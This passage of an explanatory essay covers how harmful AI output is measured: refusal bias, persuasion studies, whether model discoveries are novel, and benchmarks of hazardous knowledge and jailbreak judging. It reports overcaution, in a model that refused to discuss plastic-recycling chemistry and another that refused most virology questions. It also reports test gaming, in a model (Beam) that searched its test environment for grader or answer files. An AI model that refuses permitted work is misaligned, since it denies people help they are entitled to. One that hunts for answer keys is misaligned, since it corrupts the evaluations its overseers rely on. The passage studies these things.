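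Overall refusal rates can also hide unequal treatment. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses matched pairs of prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B fully refused at similar rates, 21.1% and 22.2%, but GPT-OSS-120B refused only one prompt of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen3.5-122B. Qwen3.5-122B was therefore more likely to answer one side's version of a question and decline the other's.

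Whether a model refuses a request can depend on the user as well as the subject. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political prompts along with short biographies of simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of these requests, and its refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's stated race. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. A test that never varies the user would not detect differences of this kind.

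### Can controversial text do harm by itself?

Controversial text can also cause harm. Hateful text can frighten the people it targets and encourage others to mistreat them, and persuasive text can lead voters or patients to decisions that hurt them. Neither has to contain a working method, or even a true statement, so anyone who measures only dangerous knowledge will miss these harms.

*The Safety Divide*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), tests whether open models, which anyone can download and run, produce harmful content. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, sent ten prompts to each of 17 models and repeated every prompt ten times. By its count, 14% of responses to a request for Holocaust denial material contained harmful content. None of the models refused a prompt built on an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

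These results show that open models can supply hateful text, but ADL's scoring makes it hard to say how much. ADL searched the responses for words such as "murder" and "racist" and for typical phrases of refusal and evasion. A response that explains why a conspiracy theory is racist can contain the same words as one that promotes it. ADL reviewed some responses by hand and acknowledges that it may have misclassified others. It also gave GPT-5 a lower overall score than the older GPT-4o, 0.75 against 0.94, and suggests that one reason may be that GPT-5 tends to give partial answers instead of refusing.

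The overall score also combines hatred with danger. A prompt about illegal firearms produced the most harmful content, at 68%. Another asked for the locations of synagogues and nearby gun shops, and ADL counted 44% of the responses as harmful even though the addresses were often wrong. ADL reasonably criticises the models for providing them so readily, but a wrong address helps an attacker less than a correct one. The test also did not measure how the responses affected readers' beliefs or actions.

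Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring an effect on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a model or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political.

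Debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the size of the effect.

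Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong. The study did not vary accuracy experimentally, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that someone spreading a falsehood with a model's help might not be at much of a disadvantage. A false political claim can succeed if people believe it, unlike a false weapon recipe, which fails when somebody tries it.

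Other evidence reduces this concern. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than a political message usually gets.

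Whether persuasion is harmful also depends on what it is used for. In the fourth experiment, the model persuaded people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. A campaign could use the same ability to persuade people to refuse a safe vaccine. To call persuasive text dangerous, an evaluator would have to identify the belief it promotes and the harm that follows from that belief, and estimate how many people would have held it anyway.

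### The reply from free expression and open inquiry

Defenders of free expression accept that speech can hurt people but deny that this justifies refusing controversial topics. The Oversight Board notes that international human rights law gives especially strong protection to political speech, including sharp criticism of leaders. The Board also holds that platforms should remove incitement to violence. Under this position, a platform could restrict a call to attack a minister but protect a cruel limerick about the same minister.

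Many products run on the same few models, so one developer's refusals can affect many products besides its own chatbot. SpeechMap argues that models have become part of how people write, search and argue, and that their refusals shape the limits of public expression. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that if companies decide which positions their models will argue for, they will gain influence even when everyone has equal access to the models. They add that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a model could leave people better informed than the campaign it replaces.

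Open inquiry supports a similar conclusion in science. Noever and McKee began their work partly because an Anthropic model refused to discuss chemical methods of recycling plastic, on the grounds that the chemicals could also do harm. Such a refusal has a downside even if nobody complains, because the researcher loses the help and a chemist with bad intentions may still find the information elsewhere.

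These arguments make a strong case against refusing to discuss a subject, but a weaker case against refusing to help with a covert campaign that sends tailored messages to thousands of people, who have not chosen the conversation and may not know who is behind it. Developers could restrict how people use persuasive text instead of which opinions it expresses, but this distinction is hard to apply to a single request. The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that compares how models handle contested topics, found that most models are more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post for a user. This makes mass posting slightly harder, but it also denies help to people who want to post an opinion under their own name.

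## Why novelty is a separate question

A language model can give dangerous or controversial answers that contain nothing new. In February 2025, people still disagreed about whether large language models (LLMs) could produce new knowledge at all. That month, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* on the online forum LessWrong. He was replying to Cole Wyeth, who had written that such models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science".

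Demski told a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no solution online. A language model suggested what was going wrong and proposed a different setup, which fixed the problem. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had got it from a website. The chemist searched again, now knowing exactly what to look for, but still found nothing. Demski could not confirm the story and drew only a weak conclusion from it.

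The replies were sceptical even of better-documented cases. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, had offered five ideas about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result that a research team had confirmed but not yet published. One commenter objected that if a model gives enough guesses to people who already know the answer, one will probably sound right. Another reported that the team had published a related finding and given it to the system.

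Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would count, so long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. His claim was hard to refute when he made it, but it is no longer true, because models have since met this standard. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry, in May 2026. *About FrontierMath* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites the result as evidence that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

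### New to whom?

An output is new to the user if they did not already know the information in it. It is new to the public record if nobody has published that information, and new to specialists if the people who work on the subject do not know it, whether or not it has been published.

A home baker who asks why a loaf collapsed may learn something that is new to the baker but already known to specialists and explained in baking manuals. Specialists can also know things they have not published, such as a result in a half-finished manuscript. Occasionally the public record contains something no living specialist knows, because the only account is in a forgotten journal.

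The mathematics challenge *First Proof* shows how much it matters which sense of "new" is used. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on the challenge's ten research-level problems, which their authors had already solved. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. A correct proof from the model could therefore be new to almost every mathematician except the person who set the problem.

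Novelty to the user matters most when assessing danger, because a would-be attacker gains from whatever he or she did not know before, even if specialists the attacker cannot consult already know it. When people call something a scientific discovery, they usually mean that it is new to specialists, not just to the user.

### When every part is public

Novelty is hard to judge when an answer assembles known facts. The planting plan for a shaded garden, mentioned earlier, doesn't appear in any book, though all the facts in it do. Yet an experienced gardener could probably have worked it out in a few minutes.

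The fact that a combination of facts doesn't appear in the literature is only weak evidence that it is novel. Twenty published facts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will have written about most of these combinations, usually because they are useless or obvious. An evaluator should therefore judge the parts and the whole separately, and also ask how much skill it took to combine them. A plan that any specialist would have drawn up the same way has little novelty even if it has never been published, but the person who asked for it may still have been unable to produce it.

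The United States government tested a dangerous case of assembly in the Nth Country Experiment, named after analysts' term for the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes how, in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, later joined by a third, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. They could use only unclassified sources and unclassified computing support from the laboratory. They communicated with the committee that monitored them only in writing, so that experts' reactions could not give them hints.

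The physicists succeeded in about three years. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a State Department memo from the period, Fulton told colleagues that the physicists had produced a "workable nuclear weapons design" while working part-time.

The design was new to the physicists and absent from the public record, but experienced weapons designers learned little from it about whether such a device was possible, since the United States had exploded its first in 1945. The law treated any weapon design information the physicists created as secret from the moment it existed, or "born classified", even though all their sources were public. A test for information that is new to specialists could have missed the danger.

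The experiment established that secrecy about the design would not have stopped a well-trained team. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report on it, suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded. These three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which is the sort of help that Bostrom calls an idea hazard. To turn a design into a weapon, a team would also need nuclear material, and the National Security Archive still regards access to it as the most significant barrier. If a language model shortened a well-trained team's design work from three years to one, it would add to the danger even if a weapons designer found nothing new in its answers.

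### New results that endanger nobody

An output can also be new but harmless, as many results in mathematics are. Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved in the summer of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the catalogue mixes deep questions with ones that few people had ever tried, so Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved problems he considered both significant and difficult. He picked 68, and a solution to any of them had to be worthy of a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

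The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In the first official run, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five problems in all, for more than $220,000 in total.

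These scores may understate what the models can discover, because writing a proof in Lean can be a large project of its own. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. This figure counts solutions by both humans and machines, so it is not a model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems.

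OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists citations among the things it had to fix. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

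About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that checking a proof in Lean can confirm its logic but not that the result is new or important. Lean would also accept a correct proof of a theorem published in 1950.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, part of the novelty was easy to achieve, because an answer to a question nobody has asked is almost certain to be new. Wyeth's proviso about conjectures constructed for the purpose guards against this, as does Bloom's list, because its problems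 were already known before any model was given them.

A fast method for factoring very large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. But most new mathematical results have no evident use to an attacker, however impressive they are, so a safety test that flagged every new theorem would be measuring novelty instead of danger.

### How to measure novelty

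The most direct way to measure novelty is to ask experts which parts of a claim they already knew. A biology result from November 2026 shows why the question should be about parts. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for vaults outside the animals and plants where they were already known. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures whose function is unknown. The researchers searched a database of 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another kind of single-celled organism), and in viruses that infect bacteria. In the laboratory, they purified protein from 15 of the candidates. Anthropic reports that seven of these formed vault-like particles, but independent reviewers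 have not yet checked its account.

Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the search results, because earlier research had pointed to vault proteins in bacteria and their viruses. He thought the real advance was the laboratory evidence that the particles form. A single novelty score for the announcement would have averaged an old finding with a new one. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources.

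Experts can only compare an idea with what they have read, so an evaluator can also search for earlier sources. One matching paper shows that an idea is old, but finding none does not prove that it is new, because the search may have used the wrong words. The chemist in Demski's story could search more effectively than most because he or she already had the working solution, but the answer might still have been in a paywalled paper or someone's laboratory notebook.

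Dates can provide some evidence of novelty that searching cannot. All 68 of Bloom's problems were open in August 2026, and no model that Epoch AI had tested by late October had training data from after June. The models also had no internet access during the test, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They therefore could not have copied a published solution unless an old one had gone unnoticed. This protection will weaken as solutions enter the training data of later models, and Epoch AI suggests leaving out the affected problems when that happens.

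### The enzyme dispute

Checking for copied ideas is even harder, because a person or a model can take an idea without repeating any sentences. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) set off a dispute of this kind on 23 September. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd repeating pattern in DNA and later adapted into a tool for editing genes.

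*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how copies of Claude searched genetic data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria, and filed a report for the scientists to review.

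Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had not published the work but had shared drafts with Claude, which he used for coding and writing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system and had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

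Much of the disagreement disappears once the parts of the claim and the senses of "new" are kept apart.

| Part of the claim | The public record | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme | Old, since earlier research had identified it | Old |
| The repeating pattern beside it | New, as far as Anthropic knows | Old, according to Mestre, whose team says it found the pattern more than a year earlier |
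| What the system does | Still unknown | Still unknown |

According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts the first row and claims only the pattern as its contribution. Both sides can therefore be right about whether the discovery was new, but they would still disagree about how Claude arrived at it.

Mestre told CNN that he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search owed more to prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Another scientist pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the team gave the agents five examples of the enzymes to start from. Yoon and colleagues, however, say the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. This is decent evidence that Claude recognised the repeats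 during the search, but something in the training data could still have made the model more likely to single out that pattern.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint over its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. An independent advisory group of mathematicians has urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the amount of computing behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The prompts would show how much direction people gave the model. An outsider would also need to search the training data to settle a charge of copying.

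A participant in the 2025 debate proposed a more relaxed view of credit. On this view, when a model suggests many half-formed ideas, most of them wrong, and a mathematician picks out and completes the good one, the two have created the result together. That seems fair, but such a result is weak evidence of what the model can do on its own. Safety evaluators can worry less than scientists do about whether an idea is original, because it is just as useful to an attacker if the model copied it.

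### Where developers' rules use novelty

Some companies' rules for dangerous capabilities distinguish novel threats from known ones. Anthropic has separate thresholds for non-novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

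In these rules, "novel" describes the weapon, not the model's text. A model might produce an original shortcut for making a weapon that armies have had for a century. It might also repeat an obscure published finding that leads an expert to a weapon nobody has made before. Scoring the model's answers for originality would put both cases at the wrong level.

OpenAI's two levels also involve different users. At the lower level, the concern is that the information would be new to the person asking, even if specialists already know all of it. An evaluator testing for that level needs participants or test questions that represent beginners, because experts' reports that they learned nothing from the model don't show that it is safe.

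A test that checks only whether an output is new can flag many harmless answers and miss most of the dangerous ones. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 answers, and ten would help an attacker. Eight of those ten arrange published material into a usable plan, and two contain something new. Another 30 answers are new but harmless, like most new theorems. The test would flag 32 answers, 30 of them harmless, and miss eight of the ten dangerous ones. People often defend an answer as "already on the internet", which also confuses a lack of novelty with safety.

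Novelty is still worth recording alongside danger. Vaccines, detection equipment and lists of controlled materials are designed for threats already identified, and a new threat might get past all of them. Two answers could therefore give an attacker the same amount of help, but an attack using the more novel one could be much harder to stop.

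## Whether a dangerous answer is correct

Dangerous knowledge has to be correct, but a reader often can't tell from the text of an answer whether it is. Suppose someone asks a model how to rebuild a car's gearbox. Its training data includes many repair manuals, so the model can easily write numbered steps with part names, tightening torques and a warning about eye protection. But the right torque for a particular gearbox may appear in only a few documents, and the model may give a plausible but wrong number. A mechanic would notice the mistake, but a grader who has never worked on a gearbox would think the answer looked competent.

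Safety researchers have the same difficulty judging answers about weapons. Few of them know how to make a weapon, and they can't safely test the method. If they mark an answer as harmful because it uses the right vocabulary and sounds confident, they are measuring its style rather than whether it is correct.

### Separating knowledge from tone

Yan and colleagues asked why jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusal training, appear to succeed so often. Under six jailbreak methods, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama3-8B responded to nearly all the harmful requests in a standard set, according to a GPT-4 judge. Yet developers do not deliberately train models on verified criminal methods, and much of the online material about such methods is fragmentary, outdated or wrong. The success rate could therefore be high because the models invent methods and the judge lacks the information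 to reject them.

The VENOM test leaves out jailbreaks and separately measures a model's factual knowledge, its ability to organise a plan, and its ability to identify harmful-sounding answers that contain nothing true. The main models tested were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

For the knowledge test, the researchers collected manuals and underground forum material on drugs, weapons and financial fraud. They used language models, with manual corrections, to turn this material into more than 20,000 questions in three formats.

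| Format | How the researchers scored it | Range across models and settings | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Share of expected keywords in the answer | 17–28% | No fixed rate |
| Multiple choice, four options | Correct only if the model chose the right option in all three shuffled orders | 41–62% | About 2% |
| True or false | Share of correct judgments | 62–67% | 50% |

The models' answers clearly showed some knowledge, but they included only about a quarter of the expected details, and the models were not much better than chance at separating true statements from false ones. The multiple-choice scores rose to between 82% and 84% when the researchers required only one correct choice out of three. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable latent knowledge, but random guessing would meet that standard 58% of the time.

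Jailbreaks succeeded nearly every time while recall was only about 25%, but the two figures come from different models and different questions, so the gap between them cannot be measured exactly. Keyword scoring also misses correct answers that are worded differently. The answer key records what a manual or forum post claimed, which may be wrong, so a model that corrects an error in the source loses marks. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their low recall is weak evidence about current models.

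To test planning, Yan and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests as 150 harmless tasks with a similar structure, such as eliminating pests instead of destroying humanity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the plans and gave all four models between 0.84 and 0.86 out of 1 for completeness, and about 0.7 for logic. Yan and colleagues treat these scores as an estimate of how useful the models could be to criminals. The scores are weak evidence of that, because a good plan for removing pests depends on facts about pests, not facts about the harmful request it replaced. The smallest model also did almost as well as the largest, so the tasks may have been too easy to distinguish them. Still, a model that arranges steps well but recalls facts badly is likely to write instructions that are convincing but wrong.

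The clearest result is that model judges often flag answers as successful jailbreaks even when the facts in them are false. The researchers wrote 50 harmful questions and answers by hand, then replaced the facts in the answers with false ones in stages while keeping the malicious tone. Each of the four models judged the answers under five published sets of grading instructions, giving 20 combinations. Once every fact had been replaced, 13 of the 20 still flagged at least 80% of the answers as successful jailbreaks. GPT-4o flagged between 60% and 100%, depending on the instructions. One combination flagged none, but this doesn't show that it detected the false facts, since a judge that never flags anything would give the same result.

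An attacker who used such a judge's verdicts to refine a jailbreak would therefore tend to get more menacing text instead of better instructions. A safety team relying on the same verdicts could report that the threat had grown when only the tone of the answers had changed.

### Questions close to the hazard

Measuring correctness requires questions with known answers, but publishing questions and answers about making weapons would itself be an information hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this by asking about knowledge close to the hazardous content but not part of it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

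The original benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. It measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, through questions about knowledge that a person would need before the hazardous step, that resembles it, or that forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more specialists screened every biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and the team had the whole set assessed against American export controls.

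Such a test is useful only if scores on the harmless questions track knowledge of the hazardous material. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two open models scored about the same on these secret questions as on the public ones. After "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, scores on both sets fell together. The smaller model's score on the public biology questions dropped from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is reasonable support for the approach, but it comes from only two models, and the same writing process produced both sets of questions.

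Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence.

WMDP is now mostly outdated as a measure of danger. One of the two open models already scored 76.3% on the biology questions in 2024, which left limited room to tell stronger models apart. Researchers still use the benchmark to test unlearning, as *ICCU* (2026) does with a 3,668-question version.

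### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built its Virology Capabilities Test to measure knowledge of what to do when a laboratory method fails, which is different from knowing facts about the method. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and most include an image. A gardener might similarly show a photograph of a yellowing tomato plant and ask which of eight possible explanations fit.

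For *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. They contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 101 of which need no image. SecureBio excluded a small portion of material it judged too hazardous.

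Virologists then answered the test questions that matched their stated areas of expertise, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

In May 2026, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported higher scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, on a par with teams of top virologists. The highest score SecureBio itself had seen as of April was lower, at 52.0%, from a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full test. The newspaper does not explain the difference, which might come from a different set of questions or from extra tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that model scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's software for working with tools, and ranks it above every human expert tested.

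SecureBio revised the test in July 2026, and it now has 279 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-model developer Reflection AI, gives results for the 107 questions that don't need an image.

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | Original test, portions matched to their fields | 22.1% |
| o3 | Original test, all 322 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Original test, all 322 | 52.0% |
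| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original test | About 54% |
| Virologists | Revised test, 107 text-only questions | 21.1% |
| Beam | Revised test, 107 text-only questions | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, another open model | Revised test, 107 text-only questions | 56.4% |

Scores on different sets of questions are not strictly comparable. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, covers only the 101 text-only questions of the original test. SecureBio runs the evaluations for its public dashboard in identical configurations, so those scores are more reliable for ranking models than scores from several testers.

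The strict scoring helps explain why the experts scored only 22%. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect one to get any credit. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others, he or she will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get it right about 53% of the time. The gap between 22% and 53% could therefore reflect a smaller difference in how often each judges a single statement correctly.

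The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists, while each human test-taker has only their own. In some cases models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. If the key contains errors, a model can get a perfect score only by giving wrong answers to those questions.

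SecureBio says the test "does not measure hazardousness per se", since every technique in it has everyday beneficial uses. But the scores do show that current models often give correct advice on specialised laboratory problems. Yan and colleagues found low recall in older models on other subjects, but given these scores, that is no reason to assume that a model's answers about virology merely sound correct.

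### Counting violations instead of correct answers

*SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers hazardous science but does not measure whether models' answers are correct. It contains 3,000 harmful requests across chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. To write them, the researchers took terms that regulations classify as hazardous, added technical synonyms, and used a language model to vary the requests. They scored how often each model gave an answer that broke safety policy. DeepSeek-R1 did so 84.9% of the time and GPT-4.1 50.3% of the time.

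Like refusal rates, these figures measure a model's willingness to answer, so a nonsensical answer can still count as a violation. About 15% of the requests ask for misinformation, so a harmful answer to them is meant to be false. Another 26% concern unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, and 4% concern violence and terrorism. The overall rate therefore covers much more than help with weapons.

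The selection of requests also affects the rate. Jiang and colleagues tested candidate requests on three small models and favoured those that drew answers an automated classifier labelled unsafe. This makes the test of refusals demanding, but it didn't require anyone to check that the small models' answers were correct.

Jiang and colleagues point out that WMDP has the opposite limitation, because its harmless questions cannot test whether a model would refuse a harmful request. The two benchmarks complement each other, so a model that scores high on both is more worrying than one that answers every harmful request but knows very little. But high scores on both still don't show that the model's answers to harmful requests were correct.

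### How much a high score can support

Critics often object that multiple-choice questions are too easy, because a real user has no list of options to give the model. For its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols as short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. Every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42% on these, although all of them beat the average human on a set of virology questions.

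Newer models have weakened this objection. World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test, consists of written-answer questions that only a handful of specialists could be expected to answer. Graders compare each answer with a list of required points and known errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, Beam scored 37.9%, and biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%. Reflection AI used three language models to grade Beam's answers, so a confident tone might still have influenced the grading, but tone has less influence when graders use a checklist written by experts than when they answer a general question about harm.

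Leaked answers are harder to rule out. If the questions were in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly only because it memorised the test. The memorised fact is still correct, but the score then overstates how well the model would do on new problems. WMDP is especially vulnerable to leaks because anyone can download it.

Evaluators reduce this risk in several ways. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, blocked certain websites when models could browse, and manually reviewed any run that a classifier flagged as cheating. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), experts supplied protocols they had carried out themselves that were not online, and wrote three questions about each. Models may also look for answers during a test. In a separate set of computer-based biology tasks, Beam searched its environment for files whose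 names suggested graders or expected answers, but found nothing useful.

Whether a model is "better than experts" depends on which experts the evaluator chose and how those experts worked. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for models that can use software tools, notes that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert, and uses biology PhDs with at least two years of programming experience. On OpenAI's short-answer questions, 19 PhD scientists had a median score of 42%, but the same scientists' consensus answers scored 54%. A model that scored 48% would do better than the median scientist but worse than the group. Virologists who are stuck usually ask their colleagues, so a model that outperforms one virologist working alone would not necessarily outperform a laboratory.

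Critics can also argue that harmless stand-ins exaggerate the danger, since a model might know standard methods without knowing the steps specific to making a weapon. WMDP's secret questions address this objection, as does SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Reflection AI ran the test on 13 open models, which scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%. The models therefore still outscored the median expert on subjects closer to the hazard, though the questions were about laboratory methods, not building a weapon.

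Low scores on the same test can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, according to SecureBio, and Reflection AI's scoring would count each refusal as a wrong answer. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model was bad at virology, even though it did very well on the few questions it answered.

The largest gap is between answering a question and helping a person. Whoever writes a test question has already chosen the details that matter and described them in the right terms, while a beginner may leave out the one detail that explains what went wrong. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a learner as far as the point where they are stuck, and that its test covers the problems on which people then most need an experienced guide. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about people that a test of models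 alone cannot confirm. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio now wants evaluations to measure whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a gap between models' benchmark performance and their usefulness to novices in a real laboratory. Novices with access to models also averaged only 28% on the virology test, according to the Hindustan Times. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has recorded oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, offers one explanation: people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

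Small error rates also compound over a long task. If a task requires ten decisions and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. An experienced scientist may find and fix the mistake, but a beginner may not know which step to suspect.

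## Drawing out what a model can say

Beginners often get less from a model than it can give, and professional testers can have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator asks a model who composed an obscure opera and gets the wrong name. The training data may not have included the answer, but it's also possible that the question was badly worded, that the model needed a search tool, or that it would have given the right name on the third attempt. A right answer is much stronger evidence of what the model can do, unless it was a lucky guess or the answer had leaked.

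Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test "elicitation". Because that work is never complete, a test result is a lower bound on what the model can do. For instance, GPT-6 Astra went from solving two Erdős problems to solving five when Epoch AI gave it more attempts and larger budgets. A search that finds no dangerous content therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce it.

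Rare answers are especially easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 3% of requests of a certain kind, an evaluator who makes 100 such requests still has about a 5% chance of never seeing one. If users make 10,000 such requests, they will get about 300 dangerous answers. This calculation covers only requests like the ones the evaluator tried, and other wordings might produce dangerous answers more often.

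A safety decision usually depends on what particular people could get from a model, rather than on everything it could ever produce. A failed search is therefore good evidence if the searchers had more skill, time and computing power than those people are likely to have, even though someone could always have tried harder. Evaluators who report a failure should state how many attempts they made, which tools they gave the model and how much they spent.

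### Three things to test

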